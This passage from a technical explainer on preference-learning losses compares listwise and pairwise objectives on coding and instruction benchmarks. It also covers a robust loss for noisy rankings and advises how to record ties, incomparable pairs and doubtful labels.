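In the mathematics tests, an answer is either right or wrong, so a strict ranking of eight answers is mostly invented. GraphDPO's lead of 3.6 and 5.1 points over the strict Plackett-Luce loss is the best evidence here that invented orders do harm. But the two losses also combine comparisons differently, so invented orders may not explain the whole lead.

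Yamashita and colleagues compared losses more cleanly by using the same Pareto comparisons to train models with POLPO, GraphDPO and pairwise DPO. They measured how often each model's answers passed every check on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and IFM5, which tests whether answers follow several instructions at once.

| Loss | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS | IFM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
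| POLPO (joint) | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 | 59.6 |
| Separate pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The joint loss did best throughout, by four points on APPS (from a single training run) and by a negligible margin on IFM5. Ranking programs by the share of tests they passed, while keeping the joint loss, lowered the two MBPP results to 42.0 and 67.4. This is modest evidence against ranking programs that pass different tests.

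Neither GraphDPO nor POLPO has been tested with human labels. The same approach could apply when people rate accuracy and style separately, with one response ranking above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. But POLPO learns nothing from a list in which no response ranks above another, and many lists may be like this.

### Rankings that may be wrong

Sometimes a ranking is complete but unreliable. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, assume that a share ρ of the probability behind each ranking could belong to any other order, including the most damaging one. Their loss is

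$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{worst ranking}).$$

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's current order, so finding it takes one sort instead of a search through every ranking. If the model has weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and the rater gave the order A, B, C, D, the ordinary loss is 1.59 and the worst-case loss is 5.75. With ρ at 0.05, the combined loss is 1.80.

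The second term penalises wide gaps. When the model ranks a single pair in the recorded order, the loss equals the soft-target loss of the previous section, with a target of 0.95. When it ranks the pair the other way round, the recorded order is the worst case, and the loss pushes the model towards that order as strongly as DPO does.

For a simplified class of models and a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues prove that training approaches the lowest possible value of this loss, and that halving the remaining error takes about four times as many samples. When the model generates new responses during training, they prove only that training approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer help. Both results concern optimisation and don't guarantee that the model learns the true preferences.

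The experiments used UltraFeedback's model-generated rankings of four responses, with deliberate errors in the training data. The table gives Kendall's tau between an 8-billion-parameter model's order and the original rankings for held-out prompts.

| Errors in the training rankings | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in 40% of lists | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
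| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Lower response moved to the top in 40% of lists | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Lower response moved to the top in every list | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

An allowance of 5% slightly lowered accuracy on clean rankings and slightly raised it on most corrupted ones. An allowance of 10% was worse than the ordinary loss in every row, so a poorly chosen ρ can do more harm than the errors. Swapping the closest neighbours in every list lowered the ordinary loss's result by only 0.04, so confusing near-equal responses is much less serious than ranking a poor response first.

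The method gives every ranking the same allowance, ρ, and ignores any doubts raters report. The derivation permits a larger ρ for doubtful rankings, but Wu and colleagues leave such adaptive choices to future work.

### Choosing between a tie, no order and a lower weight

How to handle a missing or doubtful order depends on its cause, so the rating form should have separate answers for "equally good" and "can't compare".

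| What the rater reports | What to record | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the two and found them equally good | A tie | Pulls their rewards together |
| Did not compare them, or found each better in a different way | No order | Leaves the difference between them open |
| Prefers one but lacks the knowledge or attention to be sure | The order, with a lower weight | Moves the rewards apart more cautiously |

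If the training software accepts only ordinary pairs, a developer can enter a tie twice, once in each order, giving each entry half weight. The combined loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal. For a tie inside a longer ranking, the developer can sum over both orders and add this pairwise term, although none of these studies tests the combination.

An order is not a candidate for a lower weight merely because the responses are close. The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models already expect raters to reverse close pairs, and correcting for this again would make the responses look more alike than they are. Down-weighting is for labels that are noisier than closeness explains. A version of the earlier test for lower ranks can settle this, with other raters judging a few hundred doubtful pairs and a few hundred confident ones with similar gaps in reward score:

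1. If raters reverse both kinds equally often, keep the doubtful orders at full weight.
2. If they reverse the doubtful ones more often, give those labels a scale below 1, as for noisy lower ranks.
3. If they confirm the doubtful orders only about half the time, record no order.

The developer should apply the rule to a whole type of label, such as everything marked "unsure", without looking at which response won. Removing individual orders because a reward model disagrees with them keeps only the judgments that match the model's errors. The robust loss, with ρ between 0.02 and 0.05, is worth trying for mistakes that no label reveals. Held-out human comparisons can show whether it does better than ρ = 0.
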